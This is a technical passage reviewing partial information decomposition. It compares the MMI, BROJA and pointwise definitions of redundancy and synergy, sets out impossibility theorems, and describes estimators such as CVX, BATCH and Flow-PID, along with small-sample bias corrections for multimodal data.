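In the same example, each source carries 0.918 bits on average, so under MMI R = 0.918, neither source has unique information, and synergy is 0.667 bits. MMI always assigns zero unique information to the weaker source. When two sources are equally informative, it assigns zero to both, even if they are informative about different things.

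The justification for MMI comes from Gaussian data. In *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, Barrett (2014) considered definitions in which redundancy and unique information depend only on each source's own relation to the target. He proved that they all reduce to MMI when the variables are jointly Gaussian and the target is one-dimensional. The argument does not apply outside that setting, and Riedl and Rosas (2026) warn in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that MMI may then be inappropriate, although it still gives an upper bound on redundancy.

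The Gaussian case also shows that synergy can occur without interaction in the usual statistical sense. Suppose two uncorrelated sources each have a correlation of 0.5 with the target. Each carries 0.208 bits about the target and the pair carries 0.5, so MMI gives R = 0.208 and S = 0.292. Yet the best prediction is a weighted sum of the two sources, in which the effect of one never depends on the value of the other. The pair carries 0.085 bits more than the sum of what each source carries alone, and Barrett traces this kind of excess to the logarithm in the definition of information. The excess disappears if we measure reduction in variance instead, since each source accounts for 25 percent and the pair for 50 percent.

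### BROJA

In *Quantifying unique information*, Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) started from the principle that if a source has unique information about the target, there must be a decision problem in which someone who sees only that source can do better than someone who sees only the other. How well each person can do depends on the distributions p(x1,y) and p(x2,y), not on how the two sources are jointly distributed. Unique information should therefore depend only on those two distributions, and so should redundancy, which is a source's mutual information with the target minus its unique information.

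To apply the principle, they consider every joint distribution q of X1, X2 and Y that has the same two tables as the real distribution p. The set contains all the ways in which the sources could go together without changing what either reveals alone. The atoms are

R = max I_q(X1;X2;Y)

U1 = min I_q(X1;Y|X2)

U2 = min I_q(X2;Y|X1)

S = I_p(X1,X2;Y) − min I_q(X1,X2;Y)

where each maximum or minimum is over the set, and the first line uses interaction information with the sign convention adopted earlier. A single q solves all four problems. Every distribution in the set gives the same R, U1 and U2. Only synergy involves the real p, through the total that the pair carries, so synergy is whatever the pair provides beyond the least that the two tables guarantee.

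For XOR, each input is independent of the target in its table. One q that fits both tables makes all three variables independent, so under it the pair carries no information about the target. Under the real distribution the pair carries 1 bit, so S = 1. For AND, the set includes a q in which the two inputs are always equal. Both are 0 half the time, and when both are 1, the target is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The second input then adds nothing to the first, and the pair carries 0.311 bits instead of 0.811. The difference of 0.5 bits is the synergy reported earlier.

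AND also illustrates the main complaint about BROJA. The real inputs are independent coin flips, but the q used to calculate their redundancy makes them identical. Liardi and colleagues report that several critics consider the redundancy inflated for this reason. Bertschinger and colleagues can reply that, of all continuous definitions that depend only on the two tables and have no negative atoms, theirs gives the least redundancy, the least synergy and the most unique information. It is also the only one under which the two tables alone can never establish that synergy exists. They consider this natural because synergy is supposed to come from the sources' joint behaviour. The critics' underlying objection is to the principle that only the two tables matter.

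### The two-bit copy

The three definitions differ most on the separate-bits system (the "two-bit copy" in the PID literature), where the target is a pair of independent bits, one from each source. Each source provides exactly 1 bit about every outcome, so the original measure and MMI both give R = 1, no unique information and S = 1. Both also give these values for the shared-bit-plus-XOR system, so neither can distinguish the two systems.

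Under BROJA, the two-bit copy needs no search. The target reveals both sources, so the two tables already determine how the sources go together and the set contains only the real distribution. Synergy is zero, redundancy equals the mutual information between the sources, which is also zero, and each source has 1 bit of unique information. (One row of a table in *Quantifying unique information* lists a synergy of 1 for this system. That contradicts the paper's own proof and would bring the total to 3 bits when only 2 exist.)

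The next table gives R, the unique information of either source, and S, in bits.

| Definition | Three-outcome target | Two-bit copy | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original measure | 0.585, 0.333, 0.333 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.311, 0, 0.5 |
| MMI | 0.918, 0, 0.667 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.311, 0, 0.5 |
| BROJA | 0.252, 0.667, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.311, 0, 0.5 |

As an example of the two-bit copy, suppose each video clip has a label with two parts: whether the scene is indoors, which only the picture shows, and whether somebody is speaking, which only the soundtrack shows. Adding the soundtrack to the picture lowers the ideal log loss by 1 bit. MMI attributes the whole gain to synergy, and BROJA attributes it to information unique to the soundtrack. Both answers satisfy U2 + S = 1, so measuring the gain cannot distinguish them. But they suggest different model designs. A reader of the MMI result would look for a model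 that combines picture and sound, even though two separate classifiers, one for each part of the label, would be enough.

*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) objected that the original measure, in Liardi and colleagues' summary, detects that two sources carry the same amount of information, not that they carry the same information. The proposed remedy was the identity property, which requires redundancy to equal the mutual information between the two sources when the target is a copy of both. BROJA has this property and MMI does not.

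There is also a serious argument that the two-bit copy contains redundancy. If the four outcomes are renamed A, B, C and D, nothing in the target's name shows that it was built from two bits. When A occurs, X1 rules out C and D, while X2 rules out B and D. Both sources rule out D, and it is not obvious why that should not count as redundancy. *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information* (2020) develops a definition in this spirit, in which redundancy is the information about the target in the statement that at least one of the two observed source values occurred. For the two-bit copy, this statement leaves three of the four outcomes possible, so the redundancy is 0.415 bits. The soundtrack's 1-bit gain then becomes 0.585 bits of unique information and 0.415 bits of synergy, a third attribution for the same data.

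### A pointwise definition applied to AND

The last definition is pointwise, meaning it divides the information in each case before averaging. In a single case, a source's information about the outcome is log2 (p(y|x)/p(y)). This is negative when the source makes the actual outcome look less likely, and researchers who use pointwise measures interpret such values as misinformation.

Ince proposed an earlier pointwise measure, which *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) describes. For each case, add the information from the two sources and subtract the information from the pair. The result counts as redundancy only if all three quantities have the same sign. Otherwise the redundancy for that case is zero. AND has four equally likely cases:

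| X1 | X2 | Y | From X1 | From X2 | From both | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.415 | −0.585 | 0.415 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.585 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

For AND, this definition gives an average redundancy of 0.104 bits, unique information of 0.208 bits for each input, and synergy of 0.292 bits. The other three definitions all give 0.311, 0 and 0.5 bits respectively, so their agreement does not show that the answer for AND is settled.

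The rule has a clear rationale. When both inputs are 0, either one is enough to show that Y is 0. When X1 is 0 and X2 is 1, X1 is evidence for the correct value of Y and X2 is evidence against it, so it would be odd to say that they share that information. A drawback is that Ince's atoms can be negative in other systems. Liardi and colleagues compared 19 definitions against properties that researchers have proposed. Ince's satisfies the fewest, five, and BROJA satisfies the most, 16. These counts don't rank the definitions, because the properties overlap and some are disputed.

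### What BROJA's atoms mean for decisions and communication

Suppose a person must choose an action whose reward also depends on Y, and may look at one source before choosing. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that BROJA's unique information U1 is zero exactly when looking at X2 is at least as good as looking at X1 for every possible set of actions and rewards. By a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell, this happens exactly when adding random noise to X2 can reproduce X1's relation to Y. *On extractable shared information* (2017) uses the name "Blackwell property" for the requirement that unique information be zero in exactly these cases. The transcript cue from the earlier example is a garbled copy of the tone cue, so a person who can have only one of them should always choose tone.

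MMI has no such guarantee. In the two-bit copy, it assigns X2 zero unique information, even though X2 is useful for guessing the second bit and X1 is not.

The guarantee applies to using one input instead of the other, not to using both. The two inputs of AND have identical relations to the target, so each can replace the other in any decision and both have zero unique information, but only the two together always determine the output. Zero unique information for audio therefore doesn't mean that a system with video can drop audio, because removing an input loses both its unique information and the synergy (U + S).

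*Capturing and Interpreting Unique Information* (2023) points out that this account explains only whether unique information is zero, not what the size of a non-zero value means. If audio has 0.2 bits of unique information and video has 0.1, each is better than the other for some decision, but the values don't show for how many decisions or by how much reward. Ince also objected, as Liardi and colleagues recount, that the class of decisions is too narrow. In a wider class of games, a source's advantage can depend on the relationship between the sources, which contradicts BROJA's starting principle.

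*Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (Tian and Shamai, 2025) interprets the size of synergy using a transmitter that sends separate messages to two receivers. Y is the transmitted signal, and X1 and X2 are what the receivers hear. If the receivers pool what they hear, they can receive up to I(X1,X2;Y) bits per use of the channel, for a given distribution of signals. If they work alone, each receiver's errors depend only on the joint distribution of its own signal and Y. That distribution is the same for every q in BROJA's set, so a code performs equally well under all of them. The combined rate without cooperation therefore cannot exceed what a pooled pair could receive under the least favourable q. BROJA synergy, S, is the difference between the pooled rate and this limit, so cooperation gains at least S.

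The gain from cooperation equals S when each source's relation to the target is Gaussian. In one of Tian and Shamai's examples, the first receiver receives one bit, the second receives another, and they can decode a third only by combining their signals. They get 2 bits separately and 3 together, and S = 1. The same reasoning favours BROJA over MMI on the two-bit copy, where each receiver gets its own bit and cooperation adds no information.

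This gives synergy a unit engineers would recognise, but the analogy with prediction is loose. The transmitter can spread a message over a long sequence of signals chosen so that the receivers can correct errors. Nobody chooses the labels of a sarcasm dataset that way, so the result doesn't imply that a classifier would lose S bits by processing its inputs separately.

### Properties that cannot hold together

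Several theorems rule out a definition with every desirable property, which would end these disputes. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that no definition for three or more sources can meet Williams and Beer's basic requirements while also having non-negative atoms and the identity property. Those requirements are that the order of the sources doesn't matter, that a single source's redundancy with itself is its mutual information with the target, and that adding a source never increases redundancy.

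In the counterexample, X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, X3 is their XOR, and the target is all three. The target has only 2 bits of entropy, since any two of the bits determine the third. The bit in X1 is therefore also available from X2 and X3 together, and the same is true of the other two sources. No two sources are correlated, so by the identity property no two of them share any information. This leaves three atoms of 1 bit each: information available from X1 or from the other two together, and likewise for X2 and X3. These atoms add up to 3 bits, but the total is only 2, so the remaining atoms must add up to −1 bit.

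Liardi and colleagues show that the contradiction follows from a weaker assumption, that independent sources have no redundancy in the two-bit copy. The proof also assumes that renaming outcomes does not change the decomposition. A measure can therefore avoid the contradiction by allowing negative atoms, as Ince's does, by assigning redundancy to independent sources, as MMI and the original measure do, or by depending on how outcomes are named. BROJA avoids it only because it is limited to two sources.

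Another theorem, proved by Liardi and colleagues, applies even with two sources. It shows that redundancy cannot meet the three basic requirements and also obey the chain rule of ordinary mutual information. Under that rule, the information about a two-part target is the information about the first part plus the information about the second part given the first. Let the sources X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let the target consist of X1 and Z, where Z is X1 xor X2. Taking Z first gives 1 bit of redundancy, because neither source alone carries information about Z, but once Z is known each source determines the other, so they share 1 bit about X1. Taking X1 first gives 0 bits for the same target, because X2 carries no information about X1, and once X1 is known the first source carries no further information.

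If a redundancy measure does not obey the chain rule, an analyst who decomposes a label with several parts one part at a time can get a different answer by changing the order, and neither answer may match the decomposition of the whole label. Some pointwise measures obey the chain rule, but their redundancy can be negative.

Redundancy also depends on the level of detail in the label. When the sources are two independent bits and the four-way target records both, BROJA redundancy is zero. Merging three of the four classes, so that the label records only whether both bits are 1, turns the system into AND and raises BROJA redundancy to 0.311 bits. This happens even though the inputs are unchanged and the label carries less information about them. Under MMI, merging classes never increases redundancy.

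Riedl and Rosas conclude that no definition is universally preferable and that practitioners should choose according to their problem and data. Liardi and colleagues suggest asking whether independent inputs should ever count as sharing information. They also suggest asking whether the atoms represent amounts that somebody could transmit or use, since such amounts cannot be negative, and whether the sample is small and noisy, since a small error in the probabilities must then not cause a jump in the atoms. By these criteria, BROJA suits a person choosing between two sensors, MMI suits roughly Gaussian signals with a one-dimensional target, and a pointwise measure suits a study of which inputs misled a model in particular cases.

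Choosing a definition by purpose works well if the researcher settles on the purpose before computing the results. A researcher who computes several decompositions of a case like the two-bit copy and then picks one could report either that the soundtrack is useful by itself or that it is useful only in combination, and could cite a published definition for either claim. Reporting results under at least two definitions makes this kind of selection harder to hide and shows which conclusions don't depend on the choice.

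### How the description of the inputs changes the atoms

Even under a fixed definition of redundancy, the atoms depend on how the input is divided into sources. Liang and colleagues demonstrate this with two round, overlapping clouds of points on a plane, one for each of two labels, with centres symmetric about the origin. They sampled a million points and computed the BROJA atoms twice, first with the horizontal and vertical coordinates as the sources and then with polar coordinates. The polar coordinates were the direction θ of the line from the origin through the point, between 0 and 180 degrees, and the signed distance r along that line.

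With horizontal and vertical coordinates, unique information dominates when the clouds' centres lie along one axis, and redundancy and synergy peak when the centres lie on a diagonal. With polar coordinates, redundancy is zero at every angle and θ never has unique information.

The contrast is greatest when both centres lie on the horizontal axis. The vertical coordinate is then irrelevant, and all the information is unique to the horizontal one. In polar form, θ is the same for a point and its mirror image through the origin, which is equally likely under the other label, so θ alone does not help predict the label. The sign of r shows only whether the point is above or below the horizontal axis, and neither that nor the size of r helps predict the label. Together, r and θ give the point's exact position, so all the information is synergy. As with XOR, every definition without negative atoms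 must give this result.

The problem is less severe for images and audio than the example suggests, because all 19 definitions in Liardi and colleagues' comparison give the same atoms after any reversible re-encoding of a single source. For instance, converting a recording from one lossless format to another doesn't change the atoms. Polar coordinates are different because each one mixes both original sources. The nearest multimodal equivalent is deciding where one modality ends and another begins, such as whether the words of a spoken sentence belong to the text, the audio or both. Re-encoding that discards information can also change the atoms, so a decomposition of a neural network's features describes those features and may not describe the original images or sounds.

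### Three or more inputs

A decomposition has 4 atoms for two sources, 18 for three and 166 for four, so a model that takes text, audio, video and heart rate would need 166 numbers to explain one gain in performance. Riedl and Rosas put the practical limit for a full decomposition at five sources. The BROJA definition already has a problem at three sources, because no extension to three keeps all its properties.

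*MaxEnt3D_Pid* (Makkeh, Chicharro and colleagues, 2019) provides software for a three-source decomposition related to BROJA. The software can compute, for instance, the information that two inputs share and the third lacks. Some atoms of this decomposition can be negative. When the software appeared, researchers had shown this only with isolated counterexamples, and nobody knew which features of a dataset cause it.

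A simpler approach, which Bertschinger and colleagues recommend for larger systems, is to compare one input with all the others combined into a single source. The unique information of audio relative to text and video combined has the same decision-theoretic meaning as before, and adding a fourth input can only lower it or leave it unchanged. However, this comparison cannot show whether audio overlaps with the text, the video or only their combination.

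Conditioning on the other inputs avoids the need to choose a definition of redundancy. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) uses PID to justify selecting input variables by conditional mutual information, which is U + S for a candidate relative to the variables already chosen. The paper argues that this is strictly better than ranking variables by ordinary mutual information, which rewards duplicates and misses synergy. Its algorithm adds variables one at a time. Any such search can miss an XOR pair, because neither variable looks useful until the other is in the set.

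Summary measures compress the decomposition into one number or a few. The best known is O-information, which measures the net balance between redundancy and synergy for any number of variables. It can be computed without defining redundancy, but redundancy and synergy can cancel out, as they do in interaction information. Riedl and Rosas also describe decomposing every group of three variables and combining the results. This measures redundancy and synergy separately but can miss effects that depend on four variables at once.

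Scoring each feature separately is a compromise between reporting one number and reporting thousands. *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduces PIDF, which gives each input variable three scores: the information it shares with the target, its contribution to synergy, and how much of its information is redundant. The paper tests PIDF on artificial data and on case studies from genetics and neuroscience. Twenty variables need 60 scores, which distinguish a gene that matters only in combination from one that doesn't matter at all. But three scores per gene can't always show which genes act together. If four genes all have high synergy scores, they might form two separate pairs or a single group of four, and an experimenter deciding which genes to disable together would need to know which.

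## Estimating the decomposition from images, text and other high-dimensional inputs

The definitions of redundancy start from a table of probabilities covering every combination of inputs and label. Nobody can fill in such a table for images and text. A 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels has about 10^2466 possible values, so a dataset will almost never contain the same image twice.

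Estimating the probabilities by counting gives a systematically wrong answer when inputs don't repeat. If every transcript in a dataset occurs once, each is paired with a single label, so the transcript appears to determine the label completely. The same is true of the recordings. Each input then appears to carry all of the label's entropy, as does the pair, so the only possible decomposition is one in which all the information is redundant. A balanced sarcasm dataset would show 1 bit of redundancy even if the audio were replaced with random noise.

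Estimators avoid this by simplifying the inputs or by assuming something about their probabilities. The ones below all use the BROJA definition, which keeps each input's relation to the label and searches for the way of combining the inputs that gives the least total information. If J is that minimum, the atoms are

U1 = J − I(X2;Y)

U2 = J − I(X1;Y)

R = I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) − J

S = I(X1,X2;Y) − J

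An estimator therefore needs four numbers: the information in each input, the information in the real pair, and J. An error in any of them has predictable effects. For example, if J is 0.1 bits too high, both unique terms are 0.1 bits too high, and redundancy and synergy are each 0.1 bits too low.

### CVX

CVX, the first of two estimators by Liang and colleagues, reduces each input to a few categories and then solves the BROJA problem exactly. On real datasets it works as follows:

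1. Compress the features of each modality with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most.
2. Group the compressed features of each modality into 20 clusters, without using the labels, and replace each input with the number of its cluster.
3. Count how often each combination of two cluster numbers and a label occurs. With a binary label, the table has 20 × 20 × 2 = 800 cells.
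4. Add up the cells to get two smaller tables, one for each input with the label. These have 40 cells each.
5. Among all 800-cell tables q that produce the same two smaller tables, find the one with the highest conditional entropy H(Y|X1,X2).
6. Calculate J from q and the real total from the original table, then solve for the atoms.

Maximising the entropy in step 5 minimises the information, because H(Y) is the same for every permitted q. The entropy is also a concave function of q and the constraints are linear, so any peak that the search finds is the highest one. General-purpose software had struggled with this problem. Liang and colleagues made it manageable by rewriting the entropy as

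H(Y|X1,X2) = log2 |Y| − KL(q ‖ q̃)

where |Y| is the number of labels, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and q̃ has the same input pairs as q but makes every label equally likely for each pair. Standard convex solvers can minimise that divergence directly. They can handle about 100 categories per variable, or a million cells. Very large samples cause a different problem: with 100 million or more, a cell containing one example has such a small probability that all three solvers they tried crashed.

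Since the optimisation is exact, the errors come from clustering and counting. Clustering can only lose information about the label, but it can still increase an individual atom. Suppose two inputs each reveal a balanced binary label perfectly, so R is 1 bit. Each input has two clusters, one per label, but the clustering puts one example in ten in the wrong cluster, independently for each input. Each cluster number then carries 0.531 bits about the label, and the pair carries 0.742 because their errors are independent. BROJA gives R = 0.531 and S = 0.211. This synergy exists between the cluster numbers but not between the original inputs.

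Using more clusters preserves more detail but leaves fewer examples in each cell. Liang and colleagues cite a rule that sets the number of bins to the cube root of the number of samples, so 20 clusters correspond to 8,000 samples.

### BATCH

Liang and colleagues' second estimator, BATCH, keeps the features continuous and uses neural networks instead of counts. They first train three classifiers to predict the label, one from each input and one from both, and then freeze them. The two one-input classifiers replace the tables that BROJA holds fixed. The dataset already provides the inputs, so each of these classifiers only has to estimate the probability of the label given its input.

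The search for J then works on batches of 256 examples. For each possible label y, one small network converts every transcript in the batch into a vector, and another does the same for every recording. The algorithm multiplies these vectors to fill a table of pairings:

A[i,j,y] = exp(f1(x1_i, y) · f2(x2_j, y))

Each cell gives a weight to transcript i occurring with recording j and label y. A batch has 65,536 possible pairings of transcript and recording, but only 256 of them occur in the dataset. The others combine the words of one clip with the voice from another. BATCH needs them because BROJA varies how the inputs are paired.

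At first the table does not match the classifiers' probabilities. Sinkhorn's algorithm corrects this by rescaling the rows and columns in turn until both have the right sums. Take a batch of two clips. The text classifier gives the two transcripts an 80 and a 20 percent chance of being sarcastic, and the audio classifier gives the recordings 60 and 40 percent. Each clip has a weight of one half, so the "sarcastic" layer of the table needs row sums of 0.4 and 0.1 and column sums of 0.3 and 0.2. If every cell starts at 1, rescaling the rows gives 0.2 and 0.2 in the first row and 0.05 and 0.05 in the second. Each column then adds up to 0.25. Multiplying the first column by 1.2 and the second by 0.8 gives

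| | Recording 1 | Recording 2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript 1 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Transcript 2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Column sum | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Both sets of sums are now correct. Starting from uneven cells usually takes more passes. Both sets can be exactly correct only if the two classifiers give each label the same average probability across the batch. The averages are equal in this example, but those from separately trained classifiers may not match exactly.

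The algorithm then calculates I(X1;X2;Y) from the rescaled table and trains the two small networks by gradient ascent to increase it. This quantity equals I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) − J. The classifiers fix the first two terms, so increasing it lowers J. The gradient passes through the Sinkhorn step, which consists only of multiplications and divisions. After ten passes through the data, the trained networks give J and the frozen classifiers give the other three numbers.

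Each part of the procedure introduces its own error. If the two-input classifier is too weak, it underestimates the total information, which lowers only the synergy estimate, S. Liang and colleagues recommend trying more complex classifiers until S stops increasing.

A weak one-input classifier can have the opposite effect. If the audio classifier learns nothing and predicts the same probability for every clip, the constraints make audio independent of the label. J then equals the information in the text, and everything audio adds counts as synergy, even a tone of voice that would reveal sarcasm by itself. A high synergy estimate may therefore mean only that the two-input classifier was better trained than the one-input classifiers.

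The search for J is also incomplete because small networks can represent only some tables and the algorithm pairs inputs only within a batch. If the classifiers are accurate, both restrictions can only make J too high, which raises the unique terms and lowers redundancy and synergy. Larger batches allow more pairings, but doubling the batch size quadruples the size of the table. Because CVX and BATCH lose information in different ways, Liang and colleagues advise using the two methods' estimates mainly to judge which atom is largest within a dataset.

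### Thin-PID and Flow-PID

The search is much simpler if the variables are Gaussian, because a covariance matrix then describes all their relationships. Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, introduced Thin-PID for Gaussian data and Flow-PID for non-Gaussian data.

Thin-PID treats each input as a noisy measurement of the target:

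X1 = H1·Y + n1

X2 = H2·Y + n2

Each input's relation to the target determines its matrix H and the covariance of its own noise. BROJA holds both fixed, so only the correlation between the two inputs' noises can vary. Thin-PID searches for the correlation that makes the two inputs together least informative about the target.

Two sources from the previous section show how this works. Both have a correlation of 0.5 with the target and none with each other. In this form, each source is 0.577·Y plus noise, where Y and both noises have a variance of 1. If ρ is the correlation between the noises, the pair carries

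½ log2 (1 + 0.667/(1 + ρ)) bits

The actual ρ is −1/3, which gives 0.5 bits. As ρ rises towards 1, the information falls to 0.208 bits, because two inputs with the same noise provide no more information than one. So J = 0.208 and S = 0.292, as before.

With many dimensions, ρ becomes a matrix. Thin-PID improves it by gradient descent and, after each step, limits its singular values to between 0 and 1 so that it remains a possible set of correlations. Limiting them takes computation that grows with the cube of the smaller input's dimension, while the computation for the earlier Tilde-PID grows with the cube of the two dimensions combined. Thin-PID ran more than ten times faster than Tilde-PID when both inputs had over 100 dimensions. Zhao and colleagues also proved what had been an unproven assumption behind Tilde-PID, that the search can ignore non-Gaussian combinations without missing the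 minimum.

Images, text and labels are not Gaussian, so Flow-PID transforms them first. It trains a separate normalising flow, an invertible neural network, for each input and for the target. Invertible transformations do not change the atoms, so a perfect transformation would preserve the decomposition. The flows are trained to make each input look jointly Gaussian with the target. Flow-PID then estimates the covariances and runs Thin-PID on them.

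Invertibility prevents the information loss that clustering causes, but the method requires training three networks, and suitable flows may not exist. For example, an invertible function of a binary label still has only two values, so the result cannot be Gaussian. Mutual information between Gaussian variables also has no upper limit, so the estimate for a binary label can exceed the true maximum of 1 bit. Zhao and colleagues developed the method for continuous targets and tested it on discrete ones as an extension. They acknowledge that it becomes biased when the transformed data is far from Gaussian, and that complex features or small samples can make this worse.

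A more basic limitation is that Flow-PID misses the synergy in XOR. Each XOR input is independent of the label, so their covariance is zero however the flows transform either of them. A calculation based on covariances therefore gives zero for every atom, although S is really 1 bit. Gaussian synergy, as in the example above, never involves one input changing the meaning of the other, so Flow-PID would miss sarcasm that depends purely on a clash between words and tone.

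Thin-PID and Flow-PID accept only two inputs. *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives formulas for any number of Gaussian sources, using only the covariance matrix and without a search.

### PIDReg

The methods above analyse a dataset. *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* (Ma and Yu, 2025) introduces PIDReg, which builds the decomposition into the model that makes the predictions. PIDReg is designed to predict continuous quantities, such as a person's age from brain scans. Ma and Yu argue that an explanation added after training may not match how a model works.

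PIDReg has an encoder for each modality, which produces a vector. It mixes each vector with random noise in a proportion that it learns, giving Z1 and Z2, and combines them as

Z = w1·Z1 + w2·Z2 + w3·(Z1 ⊙ Z2)

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors element by element. A final network predicts the target from Z. The atoms set the weights: w3 is synergy's share of the total information, while w1 and w2 are the shares of the two unique terms. Redundancy could belong to either input, so during training a coin flip decides which of them receives it.

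To calculate the atoms, PIDReg assumes that Z1, Z2 and the target are jointly Gaussian. It converts the target's ranks to a normal distribution and adds penalties to the training loss when the vectors, or the vectors and target together, depart from a Gaussian shape. PIDReg first trains everything together. Once the weights settle, it freezes them and continues training the encoders and the final network. The method adds a decomposition to each update during the first stage and three penalty strengths that the user has to tune.

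A third penalty is meant to keep shared information out of each vector by minimising I(Z1;X2|X1), the information X2 adds about Z1 once X1 is known, and the equivalent term for Z2. But PIDReg computes Z1 only from X1 and random noise, so this quantity is zero whatever the encoder has learned. Any effect the penalty has on training must therefore come from estimation error.

PIDReg also treats synergy inconsistently. It uses the product Z1 ⊙ Z2 to represent interactions, but calculates the product's weight, w3, from a Gaussian model. If Z1, Z2 and the target were jointly Gaussian, the best prediction would be a weighted sum of Z1 and Z2, and the product would add nothing. The weights describe how the model mixes its vectors, but a large w3 is weak evidence that the modalities interact. Changing the penalty strength could also change the learned vectors, and therefore the attribution, for the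 same dataset.

### Spurious synergy in small samples

A small sample can make synergy appear where none exists, even if the search for J is perfect. Random variation makes inputs and labels look related, and this effect grows with the number of cells. The pair of inputs has many more cells than either input alone, so most of the spurious information appears only when the inputs are combined.

The standard formula for this bias, which *Noise-invariant representations of sound emerge along the canonical cortical hierarchy* applies to recordings of neurons in the auditory cortex, is

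bias ≈ [Σ (K_y − 1) − (K − 1)] / (2N ln 2)

Here N is the number of samples, K is the number of input categories that can occur, and K_y is the number that can occur with label y. The sum runs over the labels.

Suppose 1,000 samples contain two inputs with 20 equally common clusters each and a balanced binary label, and all three variables are independent. All the true atoms are then zero. For each input alone, K and each K_y are 20, so the bias is (19 + 19 − 19)/1,386 = 0.014 bits. The pair has 400 possible combinations, so its bias is (399 + 399 − 399)/1,386 = 0.288 bits. The redundant and unique terms together cannot exceed the sum of the two single-input values, 0.027 bits, so at least 0.26 of the 0.288 bits must appear as synergy.

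The table gives the formula's results for other settings, again with a binary label and no real relation.

| Clusters per input | Samples | Spurious bits, each input | Spurious bits, pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.288 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.071 |
| 20 | 3,200 | 0.004 | 0.090 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.029 |

The formula is a first-order approximation that needs many samples per cell. In the first row, each combination of clusters has an average of 2.5 examples, or 1.25 with each label. Averaging directly over the possible counts gives a bias of about 0.35 bits, so the formula's 0.288 is too low. Counting only the combinations that occur in the sample makes the correction even smaller. About 367 of the 400 combinations would appear, and about 285 would appear with each label, so the formula would remove only 0.15 bits. *Bias in O-Information Estimation* tested a similar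 correction for three variables, which improved the estimates at some sample sizes but made them worse at others.

*Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) studies the bias of the atoms themselves and tests corrections that do not rely on this formula. It finds that with K clusters per input, L labels and N samples, the bias in synergy grows in proportion to L·K²/N, while the bias in redundancy grows no faster than L·K/N.

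One of their corrections shuffles the labels 20 times, recalculates the atoms each time and subtracts the average. In the example above, this would remove the full 0.35 bits on average, because the shuffled data has the same sparse cells as the original. When the inputs do carry information, the bias is smaller, so the correction tends to remove too much. Another correction recalculates the atoms on halves and quarters of the data and extrapolates to an infinite sample, which usually leaves the synergy slightly too high. Lorenz and colleagues recommend a weighted combination of the two, so that their errors largely cancel.

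These corrections have been found to work well when N is greater than 4·L·K². The example would need more than 3,200 samples, or more than 800 with 10 clusters per input. Without a correction, 3,200 samples would still leave about 0.09 spurious bits.

Gaussian estimates have a similar bias, which grows with the number of dimensions. For two sources and a target with d dimensions each, Lorenz and colleagues recommend more than 12d samples, or four per dimension across the three variables. Zhao and colleagues applied Flow-PID to breast-cancer data with 487 protein and 1,881 microRNA measurements per patient. If the rule extends to inputs of unequal size, that analysis would need about 9,500 patients. Lorenz and colleagues also advise against Gaussian methods for discrete targets, because the estimates can include synergy or redundancy that clearly should not be there.

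BATCH does not count cells, so these rules don't apply to it directly, but overfitting causes an equivalent problem. If the researcher evaluates the two-input classifier on training examples it has memorised, the total will be too high and the excess will count as synergy. Evaluating the classifier on new examples avoids this.

### Bounds without paired labels

Every estimate of synergy so far has required examples that contain both inputs and a label. Often a researcher instead has labelled transcripts and labelled recordings from separate sources, plus a large collection of unlabelled video. *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* (Liang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) considers this case. BROJA's R, U1 and U2 depend only on each input's relation to the label, so they can be calculated from the two labelled collections. Synergy also depends on the total information the two inputs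 together provide about the label, which is unknown, so synergy can only be bounded.

The first lower bound compares how strongly the inputs depend on each other with and without the label:

S ≥ R − I(X1;X2) + min I_r(X1;X2|Y)

The unlabelled pairs provide I(X1;X2). A convex solver can find the minimum over all joint distributions r that agree with all three collections.

The second lower bound uses disagreement between the best possible one-input classifiers:

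S ≥ c·α − max(U1, U2)

Here α measures how much the two classifiers disagree on the unlabelled pairs, and c is a constant that depends on the number of labels and the disagreement measure. If the text and audio classifiers often predict different labels but neither modality has much unique information, the modalities must have synergy. But poorly trained classifiers also disagree, so the guarantee holds only for ideal ones.

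The natural upper bound is the largest total that agrees with all three collections. Liang, Ling and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard with four or more labels, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. They therefore drop the requirement to match each input's relation to the label, which allows fast approximate solutions but loosens the bound. Calculating all three bounds took less than a minute on average for datasets of 1,000 to 20,000 examples.

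XOR shows how little these data can sometimes reveal. Every pair of its three variables is independent, exactly as with three unrelated coin flips. The collections would look the same in both cases, yet synergy is 1 bit in one and zero in the other. No valid lower bound can therefore be above zero. (The paper lists a first lower bound of 1 for XOR, but its formula gives 0.)

The bounds were also wide on real data. For MUStARD, they placed synergy between 0.11 and 0.79 bits, and 0.11 was the highest lower bound among the ten datasets in the study. For VQA, a dataset of questions about images, the range was 0 to 0.97 bits. Such ranges can still be useful if the other atoms are small. If R, U1 and U2 are all 0.1 bits and synergy is at least 0.2, synergy is the largest atom, which may be enough to justify collecting labelled pairs.

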